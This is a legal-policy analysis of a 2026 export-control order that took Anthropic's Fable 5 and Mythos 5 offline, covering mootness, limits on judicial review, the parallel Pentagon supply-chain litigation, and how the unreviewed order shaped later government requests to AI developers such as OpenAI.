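Anthropic has the strongest case for recurrence. It received the letter, it continues to release models with advanced hacking abilities, and Lutnick explicitly reserved the power to reimpose controls. In the company's earlier dispute with the Department of War, Judge Lin also found that the government had retaliated unlawfully when it designated Anthropic a supply chain risk (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*), and she called the record behind those measures "slim". If officials had acted against the company once for improper reasons,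 a judge might more readily believe that they would do so again.

That evidence is weaker than it looks. The February measures came mainly from other officials, rested on different laws and concerned what the government and its contractors could buy. A judge could accept that Anthropic has a difficult relationship with the administration and still find no reasonable expectation of another export letter. Courts also disagree about whether the measures were justified, and a divided D.C. Circuit panel upheld a parallel designation, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*. Anthropic's commitments also make another letter less likely, though early access to its models gives officials more chances to find something alarming.

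A customer has a harder task, because an order will harm it again only if Commerce restricts another model, the customer is using that model, and the restriction reaches the customer's staff. The Court heard *Consumers' Research* even though the consumers there were also harmed through their suppliers. But the FCC had to set a new rate every quarter, while Commerce sends a letter only when it chooses to.

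Legion had a stronger case than most customers on two of these points. Fable 5 had been available for only three days before the order, according to TechSpot's *A legal tech startup is suing the US government*, and Legion was already relying on it, which is good evidence that it would adopt the next model quickly. A new order would also cover Legion's Canadian developers, even if Anthropic had learned to check nationality and kept its American users online. A customer with only American employees could no longer claim that its loss of access would recur once Anthropic could reliably check nationality.

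But neither point helps show that Commerce will act. A customer that uses models from several American developers might have better odds, since it could point to the chance of a letter to any of them. Whether a judge would treat a letter to OpenAI as a repetition of a letter to Anthropic depends on how the judge defines the action.

A rival developer cannot use the exception, because it never faced the original action. OpenAI may reasonably fear a letter like the one Anthropic received, but it would have to bring its own suit and show that it faces a credible threat. Kessler's remark to Congress about the "tools at our disposal" would help, but a judge would probably still call the suit premature, since Commerce has not said what would prompt another letter.

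A class action would not have got Fable 5's customers around the same-plaintiff requirement, which the Supreme Court stated in *Weinstein* for cases "in the absence of a class action". Once a judge certifies a class, its claims can continue after the named plaintiff's own claim has ended, but no judge would have certified a class of Fable 5 customers in 18 days. In *Gerstein v. Pugh* (1975) the Supreme Court let a class continue although the named plaintiffs' claims might have ended before certification. The plaintiffs were people held in jail without a hearing, and some members of the class would always be in that position. Fable 5's customers all got their access back at once, so none of them would still have had a live claim.

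The Supreme Court may say more about whether a case can continue after the government action has ended. Alliance for Justice lists *Genalo v. Black* for argument on 13 October 2026. The case concerns Keisy G.M., a lawful permanent resident whom immigration officers held for 21 months and released in 2022. The justices added a question about whether the case is moot. If they discuss this exception, they will have to consider whether he can expect officers to detain him again.

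### When a new model replaces the old one

If Commerce restricted a successor to Fable 5, whether that was the "same action" would depend on what the plaintiff objected to in June.

The Supreme Court has rejected a very strict test of whether a dispute is capable of repetition. In *Federal Election Commission v. Wisconsin Right to Life* (2007), an advocacy group wanted to broadcast political advertisements close to an election. The Commission argued that the group had to show that its future advertisements would share every legally relevant feature of the old ones. Chief Justice Roberts replied that history does not repeat itself "at the level of specificity demanded by the FEC". The Court found it enough that the group planned similar advertisements and that the Commission might prosecute it for them.

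The D.C. Circuit is less willing to apply the exception when a dispute depends on particular facts. In *J.T. v. District of Columbia* (2020), a mother challenged the details of her child's special-education plan, which a later plan had replaced. The court accepted that a plan lasting less than four months was too short-lived to be reviewed, but it held the case moot because the next plan would raise different questions.

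Legion's argument that remote use of a model is not an export would have survived the change of model, because it applies equally to Fable 5 and Fable 5.2. An argument that the Amazon researchers' bypass was too minor to justify a shutdown probably would not have, because a new letter would concern a different bypass, different safeguards and a model with different abilities.

Frequent releases therefore make recurrence both easier and harder to show. Each new model gives Commerce another occasion to send a letter, so repetition is more likely than for a product that changes once a decade. But each new model also makes the evidence about the old one less relevant, and each release that passes without a letter makes the June order look more like an isolated event. A plaintiff can make the change in evidence matter less by focusing on the limits of Commerce's power instead of the technical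 dispute, though this would leave out the weakness of the evidence, which may be what makes a judge sympathetic.

### When the government uses a different law

A change of legal basis is more damaging. If the next letter cited only the military-intelligence regulation and not ECRA's provision on emerging technologies, the House members' question about the notice process would no longer matter, because that process is part of the omitted provision. If the government used a law that does not depend on exports, such as the Defense Production Act, the question of remote use would not arise either.

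The administration has shown with tariffs that it can switch to a different statute on the day it loses in court. It also has reasons to change the legal basis for the June order, which Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) described as an unprecedented use of export controls. A Commerce rule on remote access, or the Remote Access Security Act if it passed, would make it easier to defend a second shutdown and to dismiss a lawsuit over the first.

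A claim about process can last longer than a claim about statutory power. If Anthropic argued that the Constitution entitled it to see the evidence before officials shut down its product, a new letter without evidence would raise the same question whichever statute officials cited. The government could still respond that an emergency excuses advance notice and that each emergency is different. A customer would find this claim harder to make, because the government did not order the customer to do anything.

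The main obstacle is that there has been only one such order. The Next Web described it as the first time Washington had used export controls to pull a commercial AI product off the market, so a plaintiff has no earlier example to show that officials will do it again. Plaintiffs who met the recurrence requirement could usually point to a history. The father in *Turner* had faced several contempt proceedings, and Kingdomware had bid for many contracts. Judge Jones likewise relied on the fact that the Louisiana trial judge had issued the same heat-alert order twice.

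A second letter to Anthropic, even one that Commerce withdrew just as quickly, would greatly strengthen the company's argument. If both letters relied on the same legal theory, a judge could decide whether remote use is an export without guessing what Commerce might do next. Until then, Anthropic might persuade a judge that it can expect another letter, but Legion probably could not.

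## Limits on review while an order is in force

The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 was in force from 12 to 30 June, so no judge could have dismissed a lawsuit over it as moot during that time. But an order can be unreviewable even while people have to obey it. Export controls come close to this because Congress has exempted them from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law under which people normally sue agencies. The exemption applies no matter how long an order lasts.

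### The exemption in ECRA

The APA requires judges to set aside agency decisions that are arbitrary, exceed the agency's powers or were made without a required procedure. Judges also decide for themselves what powers a statute gives the agency. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the APA forbids them to defer to an agency merely because a statute is ambiguous.

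Section 4821 of Title 50 of the U.S. Code exempts decisions under ECRA from the APA's sections on public comment, hearings, licences and judicial review. A court therefore cannot use the APA to set aside an export restriction as arbitrary. The only exceptions concern penalties, which Commerce can generally impose only after a hearing. In theory, a company could get a hearing by ignoring an order and waiting for Commerce to fine it. Few would try, because a wilful violation can also bring a criminal fine of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison.

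The usual defence of the exemption is that export decisions depend on intelligence and foreign policy, which judges know little about, and that delay can do irreversible harm, because no ruling can bring back a sensitive item that has left the country. The argument is strong for centrifuge parts and would also apply to a model's weights. It is weaker for remote access, which a developer can cut off at any time, although the developer cannot take back answers users have already received.

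Section 4821 preserves one congressional check by requiring the President to notify two committees before amending the export regulations. But an "is informed" letter to one company does not amend the regulations, so it probably does not trigger this requirement.

Legion's complaint relied partly on the APA, and Commerce would almost certainly have cited the exemption in § 4821. Legion could have answered that the exemption covers only functions exercised under ECRA, and that issuing an order beyond Commerce's powers is not such a function. Judges would probably have rejected this argument, because the exemption would then protect only lawful orders, which do not need it.

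### Claims that survive the exemption

When the APA does not apply, a plaintiff can still argue that an agency acted ultra vires, meaning beyond its legal powers. Judges heard such claims long before Congress passed the APA in 1946. But the plaintiff has to show much more than an ordinary legal mistake.

The D.C. Circuit applied this standard to export controls in *Changji Esquel Textile Co. v. Raimondo* (2022). In 2020 Commerce had put Changji Esquel, a yarn maker in China's Xinjiang region, on its Entity List, which restricts exports to the companies it names, alleging that the company used forced labour. The company argued that the law clearly barred Commerce from using the list to punish human rights abuses. The court refused to suspend the listing. It asked only whether Commerce had plainly exceeded its powers and violated a specific prohibition that was clear and mandatory. It reasoned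 that human rights can be a matter of foreign policy, and that no provision of ECRA clearly forbade Commerce to treat them that way.

FedEx lost on similar grounds the same year, after arguing that Commerce could not hold it liable for helping with an illegal export unless it knew the package broke the rules. The court only had to decide whether Commerce's reading of the law was plainly wrong, not whether it was the best one. In *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), the Supreme Court compared ultra vires claims to a "Hail Mary pass", a desperate long throw late in an American football game.

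The ultra vires standard could have changed the outcome of a suit over the June order. Customers seem to have had the better argument on whether remote use of a model is an export. That is enough to win under the APA, but under the ultra vires standard Commerce wins unless its reading is plainly wrong. Commentators who called the question novel and uncertain were implying that Commerce's reading was not plainly wrong.

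The procedural objection was stronger. ECRA itself requires the interagency and public notice process that the four House members asked about, so the exemption from the APA's comment rules does not remove it. If Commerce skipped that process, it came close to violating a clear and mandatory limit. But a plaintiff would also have had to defeat Lutnick's second legal basis, the military-intelligence regulation. When courts review agency action outside the APA, they leave judgments such as how much risk of diversion is "unacceptable" to the agency.

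Constitutional claims are easier to bring. In *Webster v. Doe* (1988), the CIA had dismissed an employee after he disclosed that he was gay. The Supreme Court held that he could not sue under the APA, because Congress had left such dismissals to the director's discretion. It allowed him to bring constitutional claims because Congress had not clearly barred them. ECRA does not clearly bar constitutional claims either.

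A challenger could argue that an order restricts speech. The closest precedent comes from export controls on encryption software. In 1999 a Ninth Circuit panel ruled for Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wanted to publish an encryption program, and held that the licensing rules were an unlawful restraint on speech. The full court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules and the full court never decided the question. Courts have not settled whether a model's answers count as the developer's speech, or whether customers have a right to receive them.

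A plaintiff who won outside the APA might also get narrower relief. Vacatur rests on the APA's instruction to "set aside" unlawful action, so Legion might have won only an injunction that protected itself. Anthropic could then have restored Fable 5 for Legion while leaving it off for everyone else.

### Evidence the company has not seen

Another constitutional claim is that the government acted without due process, which usually requires advance notice and a chance to respond. On 12 June officials gave Anthropic a few hours' warning and, by its account, only verbal evidence.

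The most useful precedent is *Ralls Corp. v. Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States* (2014). In 2012 President Obama ordered Ralls, an American company with Chinese owners, to give up four wind-farm projects near a Navy training site in Oregon. The statute he used expressly exempts the President's decisions from judicial review, but the D.C. Circuit still heard the company's due process claim. The court ruled 21 months after the order that the government should have shown Ralls the unclassified evidence and let it reply.

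The same court applied a similar rule in August 2026 to Hesai, a Chinese technology company that the Defense Department had put on a public list of Chinese military companies. Unless the government shows a particular need for haste, it must notify the company, disclose the unclassified material it relies on and let the company answer in writing. But Judge Lin, citing the case in her August ruling, noted that the court sent the matter back to the department without cancelling the listing. A company can therefore win on due process and remain under the restriction while the agency redoes the procedure properly.

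In June, the risk that others would find the bypass could have justified acting before a hearing. That risk would not obviously excuse withholding the evidence afterwards, although Commerce could argue that the daily negotiations that followed served as Anthropic's hearing and that Anthropic reviewed the evidence with officials.

Customers would have had no such access, and they also have a weaker right to it. In *O'Bannon v. Town Court Nursing Center* (1980), the Supreme Court held that nursing-home residents had no right to a hearing before the government cut off payments to their home, even though many of them would have to move. The government had acted against the home and harmed the residents only indirectly. Commerce would have argued that it had likewise acted against Anthropic and harmed Legion only indirectly.

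Plaintiffs face even more difficulty when evidence is classified. Judges can read it in private and rule without showing it to the company. In some cases the government can invoke the state secrets privilege to keep it out of court altogether. A judge who hears only one side's account of a technical flaw may not notice that the account is mistaken.

Congress has sometimes linked secrecy to a bar on lawsuits. Under 10 U.S.C. § 3252, one of the laws the Pentagon used against Anthropic, the Secretary can limit what he discloses about a decision to exclude a supplier. If he does, no federal court can review an action "under such authority." An analysis on the legal site Lawfare argued that this wording may bar review only of the decision to withhold information, and that Anthropic had other ways around the bar. The government did not rely on secrecy and filed its whole record on the public docket.

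### Who can sue, and who wants to

Anthropic was the obvious plaintiff in June, but it had practical reasons not to sue. A court would probably have taken weeks to grant even temporary relief, while officials could restore the models as soon as they were satisfied with a new classifier. Anthropic also expected to release more models with strong hacking abilities, and the same department could restrict each of them. A court victory would have benefited every American developer, but only Anthropic would have damaged its relationship with the regulator.

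This reluctance had limits, because Anthropic was suing another part of the government at the time. On 18 June, while Fable 5 was switched off and the company was negotiating daily with officials, its lawyers asked the D.C. Circuit to combine two petitions against the Pentagon, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. That litigation had not ended the company's cooperation with other parts of the government. In April, five weeks after it sued, it was discussing the use of Mythos with White House officials. So fear of the government does not fully explain why it didn't challenge the June order in court. Negotiation offered a faster way to get its products back.

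The customers wanted to sue, but their claim was less direct. The order did not cover American customers, so Commerce could have argued that they lacked standing to sue the government because Anthropic's own decision to switch the models off for everyone caused their loss.

That argument would probably have failed. In *Bennett v. Spear* (1997), the Supreme Court accepted that a plaintiff can sue over government action that has a coercive effect on someone else, who then harms the plaintiff. In *Diamond Alternative Energy v. EPA* (2025), it let fuel producers challenge rules that required carmakers to sell fewer petrol cars, because the producers would predictably sell less fuel. A company that cannot tell foreign users from American ones will predictably cut off both. Legion's case was simpler because it had Canadian developers.

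A customer who sues also has to show that a ruling would help. An injunction would have bound Commerce but not Anthropic, which could have kept the models offline in case a higher court restored the order. A judge would probably have accepted that Anthropic would bring the models back, since it had said it wanted to. But a cautious developer might wait for the appeal, and its customers could not make it act sooner.

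Foreign users outside the United States had the weakest claims. The Supreme Court has held that foreign organisations operating abroad have no rights under the US Constitution, and § 4821 removes the ordinary statutory claim. They would have been left with an ultra vires claim, which is the hardest to win. The British testers who lost access in the middle of an evaluation were part of the British government, which would be more likely to contact US officials directly than to sue.

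### The Pentagon case in two courts

By contrast, Anthropic sued over the Pentagon's 2026 measures against it on 9 March, and by the end of September two courts had ruled on whether the government had acted legally. The company went to two courts because Hegseth had used two statutes, and challenges under them go to different courts.

The older statute, § 3252, dates from 2010 and lets the Secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive national security systems. It sets out no special procedure for lawsuits, so Anthropic challenged the designation under the APA in a federal trial court in San Francisco, where it also challenged the President's directive and Hegseth's ban on contractors. The newer statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, covers information technology more widely. A company excluded under that law has 60 days to petition the D.C. Circuit directly, according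 to a Lawfare article from the time.

Judge Lin suspended the measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. The government's evidence was mainly a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, the under secretary who was also negotiating Anthropic's contract. He wrote it on 2 March, one business day after Hegseth publicly ordered the designation, and warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation.

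Anthropic had never had a chance to answer the claim that it could interfere with Claude during an operation. Once the department has installed a Claude model on its classified systems, Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut it down, and the department tests each new version before using it. By late March Michael had stopped making the claim, and the government argued instead that the company might secretly sabotage a future version. Judge Lin replied that many software suppliers could try that, and found that Anthropic differed only in having asked the department questions about how it used Claude and having publicly explained why it refused the contract terms.

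She concluded that the measures violated the First Amendment because they were retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism, and that the government had denied the company due process. She also found that the designation broke § 3252, which requires the Secretary to consider less intrusive measures first and to explain to congressional committees why they would not work. The record contained only a bare statement that none were available. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael had emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to agreeing a contract, which was hard to reconcile with calling it a hostile company.

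Anthropic lost completely on its claim that the President acted ultra vires because neither the Constitution nor any statute let him order every agency to stop using its products. Judge Lin found that Anthropic's few passing references to procurement laws did not show that the President had clearly exceeded his powers. A fuller argument might have done better, but the claim closely resembled the one that a challenger to the June order would have needed, and it failed even though the judge thought the government's conduct indefensible.

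The D.C. Circuit was more sympathetic to the government from the start. On 11 March, Anthropic asked it to suspend the exclusion under the 2018 law. Three judges refused 28 days later, on 8 April, but agreed to hear the case quickly. They weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference with how the department obtained AI during an active military conflict. Both sides argued the case on 19 May and then filed more briefs, partly because the department had reconsidered its decision and Anthropic had challenged the result.

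On 25 September the D.C. Circuit ruled for the government by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Katsas, who had also written the *Changji Esquel* opinion, wrote the majority opinion, and Judge Neomi Rao joined him. He held that the department had "ample support" for treating Claude as a national security risk (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). Restrictions that Anthropic builds into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The two sides had also disagreed about whether the contract barred the use of Claude in an overseas operation that was under way. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

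### Why the courts disagreed

The wording of the two statutes explains part of the difference. Under § 3252, a supply chain risk is the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a system. Judge Lin could not see how an American company that openly argued over contract terms fitted that description. The 2018 law refers to the risk that "any person" may sabotage or otherwise "manipulate" the technology, and it is easier to say that a supplier manipulates a product by building limits into it. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's own words point to a different kind of threat. The objection is serious because a reading this broad could cover any supplier that limits how customers use its software, as most suppliers do.

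The two courts also reviewed different measures. Judge Lin considered a ban across the whole government and a boycott by military contractors, neither of which the government could easily connect to the security of particular systems. The D.C. Circuit considered only the Pentagon's decision to exclude Claude from its own supply chain. Judge Lin had written that the department was free to choose its AI supplier, so the two rulings conflict less than the headlines suggest.

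Judge Lin and the D.C. Circuit majority disagree about motive and process. Judge Lin read Hegseth's attack on Anthropic's "sanctimonious rhetoric" as direct evidence that he was punishing speech. The majority found that the department had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term the department considered essential, not because of the company's views on regulating AI. Both readings are plausible because Anthropic refused the term and publicly explained its refusal at the same time. Judge Lin's account better explains why the government went so far beyond ending the contract. The majority's account is more convincing for the exclusion alone, since a military that cannot use a product as it wishes has a reason to replace it, whatever the supplier says in public.

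The majority found that Anthropic had received prompt notice and a fair chance to contest the exclusion. In its request for a rehearing, Anthropic says that the Secretary skipped the advance notice Congress required, justified this in a single sentence about urgency, and left the company with "less procedural protection than purported foreign terrorist organizations", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The comparison is rhetorical but has a legal basis, because in 2001 the D.C. Circuit gave such organisations a right to see unclassified evidence. If one sentence about urgency is enough to postpone notice, Commerce could easily have met that standard in June.

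Supporters of the government think Judge Lin gave too little weight to the military's position. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement for the conservative America First Policy Institute, agrees with her that invoking "national security" cannot end judicial review. But he argues that a supplier that keeps control over lawful military uses creates real operational uncertainty. Her ruling lets the department respond by buying from someone else, but not by labeling the supplier a potential saboteur.

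On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Former CIA director Leon Panetta, other former security officials and a group of Catholic theologians supported the request, according to Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*. Full-court rehearings are rare, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, counts three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that had favoured the executive, and thinks a rehearing is likely. The court had not announced a decision when he wrote on 20 November. In the meantime, the exclusion under the 2018 law stands, even though Judge Lin has cancelled the designation under § 3252. Both sides had agreed to pause the government's Ninth Circuit appeal against the March injunction until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

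### Why the Pentagon's measures reached a judgment

The most important difference from June is that the government did not withdraw. It had chances, including when the department reconsidered the exclusion in the spring, but kept defending the core of its position. Hegseth's statement of 27 February called his decision "final", and he had announced it to the whole country, which made a quiet retreat awkward. Lutnick's letter, by contrast, went to one company and left him free to change his mind.

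Anthropic also had ways to sue that ECRA does not offer. It won against eight civilian agencies under 5 U.S.C. § 558, a section of the APA that forbids agencies to impose sanctions without legal authority. Section 4821 excludes § 558 from export-control cases, along with the sections that let Judge Lin find the designation arbitrary. Only her constitutional findings would have been available against an export order, and they relied heavily on angry public statements by the President and Hegseth. Commerce's letter of 12 June was dry and cited two provisions. A challenger could have looked for a connection between the two episodes, but would have started with much less evidence of bad motive.

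Anthropic also had more reason to fight in February than in June. In February the Pentagon wanted the company to abandon two limits that Anthropic described as central to its purpose, and no technical fix could settle that dispute. In June officials wanted a better safeguard, which the company was able to build.

The lawsuits had useful effects before any final ruling. Government lawyers told the court that military contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the department, and for writing software for national security systems under a general licence. The law firm Wiley lists these statements in *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*. Contractors who had read Hegseth's post as a total ban learned that the government would not defend it as one. Nobody obtained a similar clarification of the June order from Commerce in court.

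But even the fast cases were slow compared with an emergency order. The D.C. Circuit took 200 days to decide a petition it had agreed to expedite, and refusing temporary relief alone took it ten days longer than the whole June shutdown lasted. Anthropic's two rulings therefore depended on the Pentagon keeping its measures in place for months and on the contract talks failing. If Michael and Anthropic had signed the agreement he thought was close on 4 March, the company would probably not have sued five days later, and the February measures might have gone unreviewed too.

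## How an action no court has judged becomes a precedent

No court reviewed the June order, but it changed what AI developers expect from the government. It can now serve as a precedent by conduct, an unreviewed action that later officials and companies take as a guide.

Lawyers normally use "precedent" for a court's decision on a point of law, which lower courts must follow. The judges give reasons, so a lawyer can work out which other cases the decision covers. A precedent set by conduct does not legally bind anyone, so the June order would not stop Lutnick from sending OpenAI the same letter tomorrow or from never sending another one.

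A published rule binds the companies it covers and, until the agency changes it, the agency too. Companies can usually challenge a rule under the APA, and under *Corner Post v. Board of Governors* (2024) they have six years to sue from the day it first injures them. ECRA exempts export rules from these challenges, but exporters can at least read the rules, lobby against them and bring the narrower claims that remain.

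After the June order, other developers had to guess what would bring them a similar letter. The cause might have been Mythos 5's hacking abilities, the Amazon bypass, Anthropic's response by phone or its quarrel with the Pentagon. A developer that cannot tell which it was has reason to be careful about all four. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* concluded that developers now need the government's permission to release a frontier model. The letter covered only two models from one company, so it created no such legal requirement, but it is more plausible that developers would behave as if it had.

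### Past practice as a legal argument

Government lawyers can also cite past actions in court. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his Commerce Secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled against him in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). Justice Felix Frankfurter agreed with the result but accepted that long practice can help define a President's powers. The practice had to be "systematic, unbroken", long known to Congress and never questioned before.

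In *United States v. Midwest Oil Co.* (1915), the Court let the President withdraw public land from private claims, partly because earlier Presidents had done so at least 252 times. Frankfurter found only three seizures comparable to Truman's, all from the second half of 1941, and thought them too few, too brief and too thinly justified to establish a presidential power to make them.

In *NLRB v. Noel Canning* (2014), the Court relied on past practice both to extend a power and to limit it. The Constitution lets the President fill vacant posts without the Senate's consent while the Senate is in recess. President Obama had appointed three members of the National Labor Relations Board, which oversees union disputes, during a three-day break. Five justices read the power broadly because Presidents had used it broadly for decades. But they found almost no appointments during breaks of less than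 ten days, so Obama's were invalid. They also held that a practice can count even if people have disputed its legality, a looser test than Frankfurter's. Justice Scalia, who agreed only with the result, called this an "adverse-possession theory of executive authority", after the rule that someone who openly occupies land for long enough can become its owner.

On either test, the June order is very weak evidence of a power to restrict remote use of AI models. It happened once and lasted 18 days. Four House members questioned its legal basis within a week, and the House had already passed a bill that would be largely unnecessary if the power existed. Frankfurter was writing about the President's constitutional powers, while Commerce relied on a statute. Under *Loper Bright*, judges can still give weight to an agency's reading of a statute if the agency adopted it early and kept to it. This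 principle favours the customers, because Commerce's long-standing position was that remote use of software is not an export. Novelty can also count against the government. When the Supreme Court struck down the tariffs in February 2026, it noted that no President had used the emergency statute to impose tariffs in the statute's roughly fifty years.

An action no court has judged could gain legal weight through repetition. Suppose Commerce sent ten such letters to several developers over five years, the developers complied, and Congress amended ECRA in that time without restricting the practice. A government lawyer could then argue that Congress had accepted it. The Supreme Court reasoned similarly in *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981). It upheld the suspension of Americans' legal claims against Iran under the deal that freed the hostages in Tehran, partly because Congress had long tolerated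 Presidents settling such claims.

Mootness would help the government build this record. If officials withdraw each letter before a judge rules, the history contains many uses of the power and no judgment against it. A challenger could reply that companies complied because they had no time to sue, not because they agreed that the letters were lawful, but would have to make that argument about every letter.

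Lawyers at HSF Kramer point out that BIS sent "is informed" letters to the chipmaker Nvidia as recently as 2025. One letter that April required a licence for Nvidia's H20 chip, which the company had designed for the Chinese market. Nvidia lobbied instead of suing, and by July the government had told it that licences would follow. So when Commerce wrote to Anthropic, it was using a type of letter that a much larger company had already accepted without going to court. Nobody had tested whether the same type of letter could cover an internet service.

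### Why a request can work like an order

Emergency actions need far less repetition to affect companies. A developer only has to believe that officials might issue an order and that a court would not stop it in time, whether or not it thinks the order would be lawful.

A Cato Institute commentary observed that hardly anyone expected the June order, and that the possibility of export controls on models had not been shaping the laboratories' decisions. The order showed that Commerce could get a model switched off the same day it sent a letter, without having to pay compensation afterwards.

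The longer a threatened shutdown would last, the less likely it has to be for a developer to comply with officials' requests. Suppose officials ask a developer to delay a new model for 14 days, and the developer cares only about how many days the model is off the market. If refusing might bring an 18-day shutdown, like the one in June, complying makes sense only if the chance of a shutdown is above 14/18, or about 78%. If the developer fears a 90-day shutdown, a 16% chance is enough. In practice the threshold is lower, because a shutdown after launch also harms customers who have started to depend on the model, and the developer will need the same officials' goodwill for its next release.

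The quick withdrawal of the June order prevented a ruling, which leaves the threat legally intact. But it also suggests that the next shutdown might be short, which makes a refusal less frightening.

### The GPT-5.6 request

The first test of the precedent came on 24 June, while Fable 5 was still offline. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the company would release its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners first because the federal government had asked it to. The Information, which first reported the news, described a "new normal" for developers after the government's confrontation with Anthropic.

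The request came from two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Altman also discussed the model that day with Lutnick, who wanted to be sure every relevant part of the government had tested and approved it. Axios reported that the US government had not previously asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

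The limited release began on 26 June. About 20 organisations got access, with no public list and no way to apply, according to the law firm Steptoe. Accounts differ on who chose them. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (OpenAI, 2026) describes them as trusted partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reported that customers needed the government's clearance, and that OpenAI submitted names and officials gave feedback. That difference might have decided a lawsuit, because a company that informs officials of its choices is still making them.

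On 7 July a source said that officials had given OpenAI a green light after the Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the model. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) also quoted a White House official's denial: "No such permission is required or granted." The official said that companies alone decide on releases. OpenAI released the model to everyone on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began (Axios, *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool*, 2026).

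OpenAI may have had reasons to comply that were unrelated to Anthropic's shutdown. A source told Axios that the company had been working with officials on the release since before 12 June, and that officials intervened because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability. In April, Anthropic had limited an earlier version of Mythos to selected partners without a government order. A company about to release a model good at finding software flaws might well want the government to look at it first, even if only to share the blame for any harm.

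OpenAI agreed to the limited release but said that this kind of process should not become the "long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from people who need them. It agreed because it thought this was "the strongest path to broader availability in the coming weeks". That reasoning makes most sense if OpenAI thought that refusing would delay the broad release even longer, and Fable 5 was a current example of how that could happen.

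An official told Axios, in remarks quoted by Transformer, that the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause its release. A request to OpenAI succeeded less than two weeks after the order. The comparison is rough and cannot isolate the effect of the order, because Anthropic is a different company and its relations with the administration were much worse. It also isn't clear whether the official meant a request before Fable 5's launch or the telephone calls on 12 June. At most, the GPT-5.6 episode shows that the order probably made OpenAI's decision easier. Because the order was still in force, the episode is little evidence of how developers treat an order that officials have withdrawn.

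### The voluntary framework of Executive Order 14409

OpenAI and the White House both linked the request to Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to create a classified test of models' hacking abilities, with the director of the National Security Agency deciding which models count as "covered frontier models". Agencies also had 60 days to design a voluntary framework through which developers can give the government access to those models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners, whom developers and officials can choose together. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, but Trump rejected it because he worried that it would stifle innovation, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity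 Policy* (2026).

Under section 3(c) of the order, nothing "in this section" authorises a licensing requirement for new models. The White House official who denied giving OpenAI permission cited this as a bar on mandatory licensing, but it only prevents officials from using the framework itself as the legal basis for one. Section 5(a) preserves every agency's existing legal authority, including Commerce's powers under ECRA. Ten days after Trump signed the order, Commerce used those powers to impose a licence requirement on Fable 5.

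Under Section 5(c), the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government. Presidents routinely include this clause. Because of it, a developer cannot sue to hold officials to the promise that testing is voluntary.

The GPT-5.6 request did not quite follow the framework either, since agencies had not finished designing it. The order provides for testing before a model goes to trusted partners, but it has no step at which officials ask a company to hold back the broad release afterwards.

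The administration had finalised the framework by 3 August, but an official gave no details of its contents (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). The White House had not disclosed the testing metrics or when companies would start using them (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The document was still unpublished on 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*), and a lawsuit now seeks records of the government's model reviews. The government has good reason to classify the hacking tests, because attackers could learn from a published test which abilities matter most. That reason doesn't obviously extend to the procedure, such as who decides, how long a company must wait and what happens if it disagrees.

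The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, noted that a developer could apparently release its model despite the government's concerns, but would know that it might face legal and financial backlash. HSF Kramer's lawyers say the threat of export controls backs the framework. Kessler made the same connection when he defended the June order to Congress. His remark is better evidence than the law firms' reading because he runs the bureau that would send the letter.

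### Requests and rules after the order ended

Developers' behaviour after 30 June is a better test of a withdrawn order, but there is less evidence about it.

In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the UK's AI Security Institute until US officials had reviewed them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes the explanation "because they're American companies". The administration wanted to ensure that US systems were secure before the companies shared them with partners, according to *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers*, a Reuters report in Deccan Chronicle (2026). In June the British institute had lost access because of a binding order, whose legal basis lawyers could examine. In September officials sought a similar result without a binding order. This suggests that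 officials now expect developers to take such requests seriously, though they could have expected that anyway from two companies already working closely with them.

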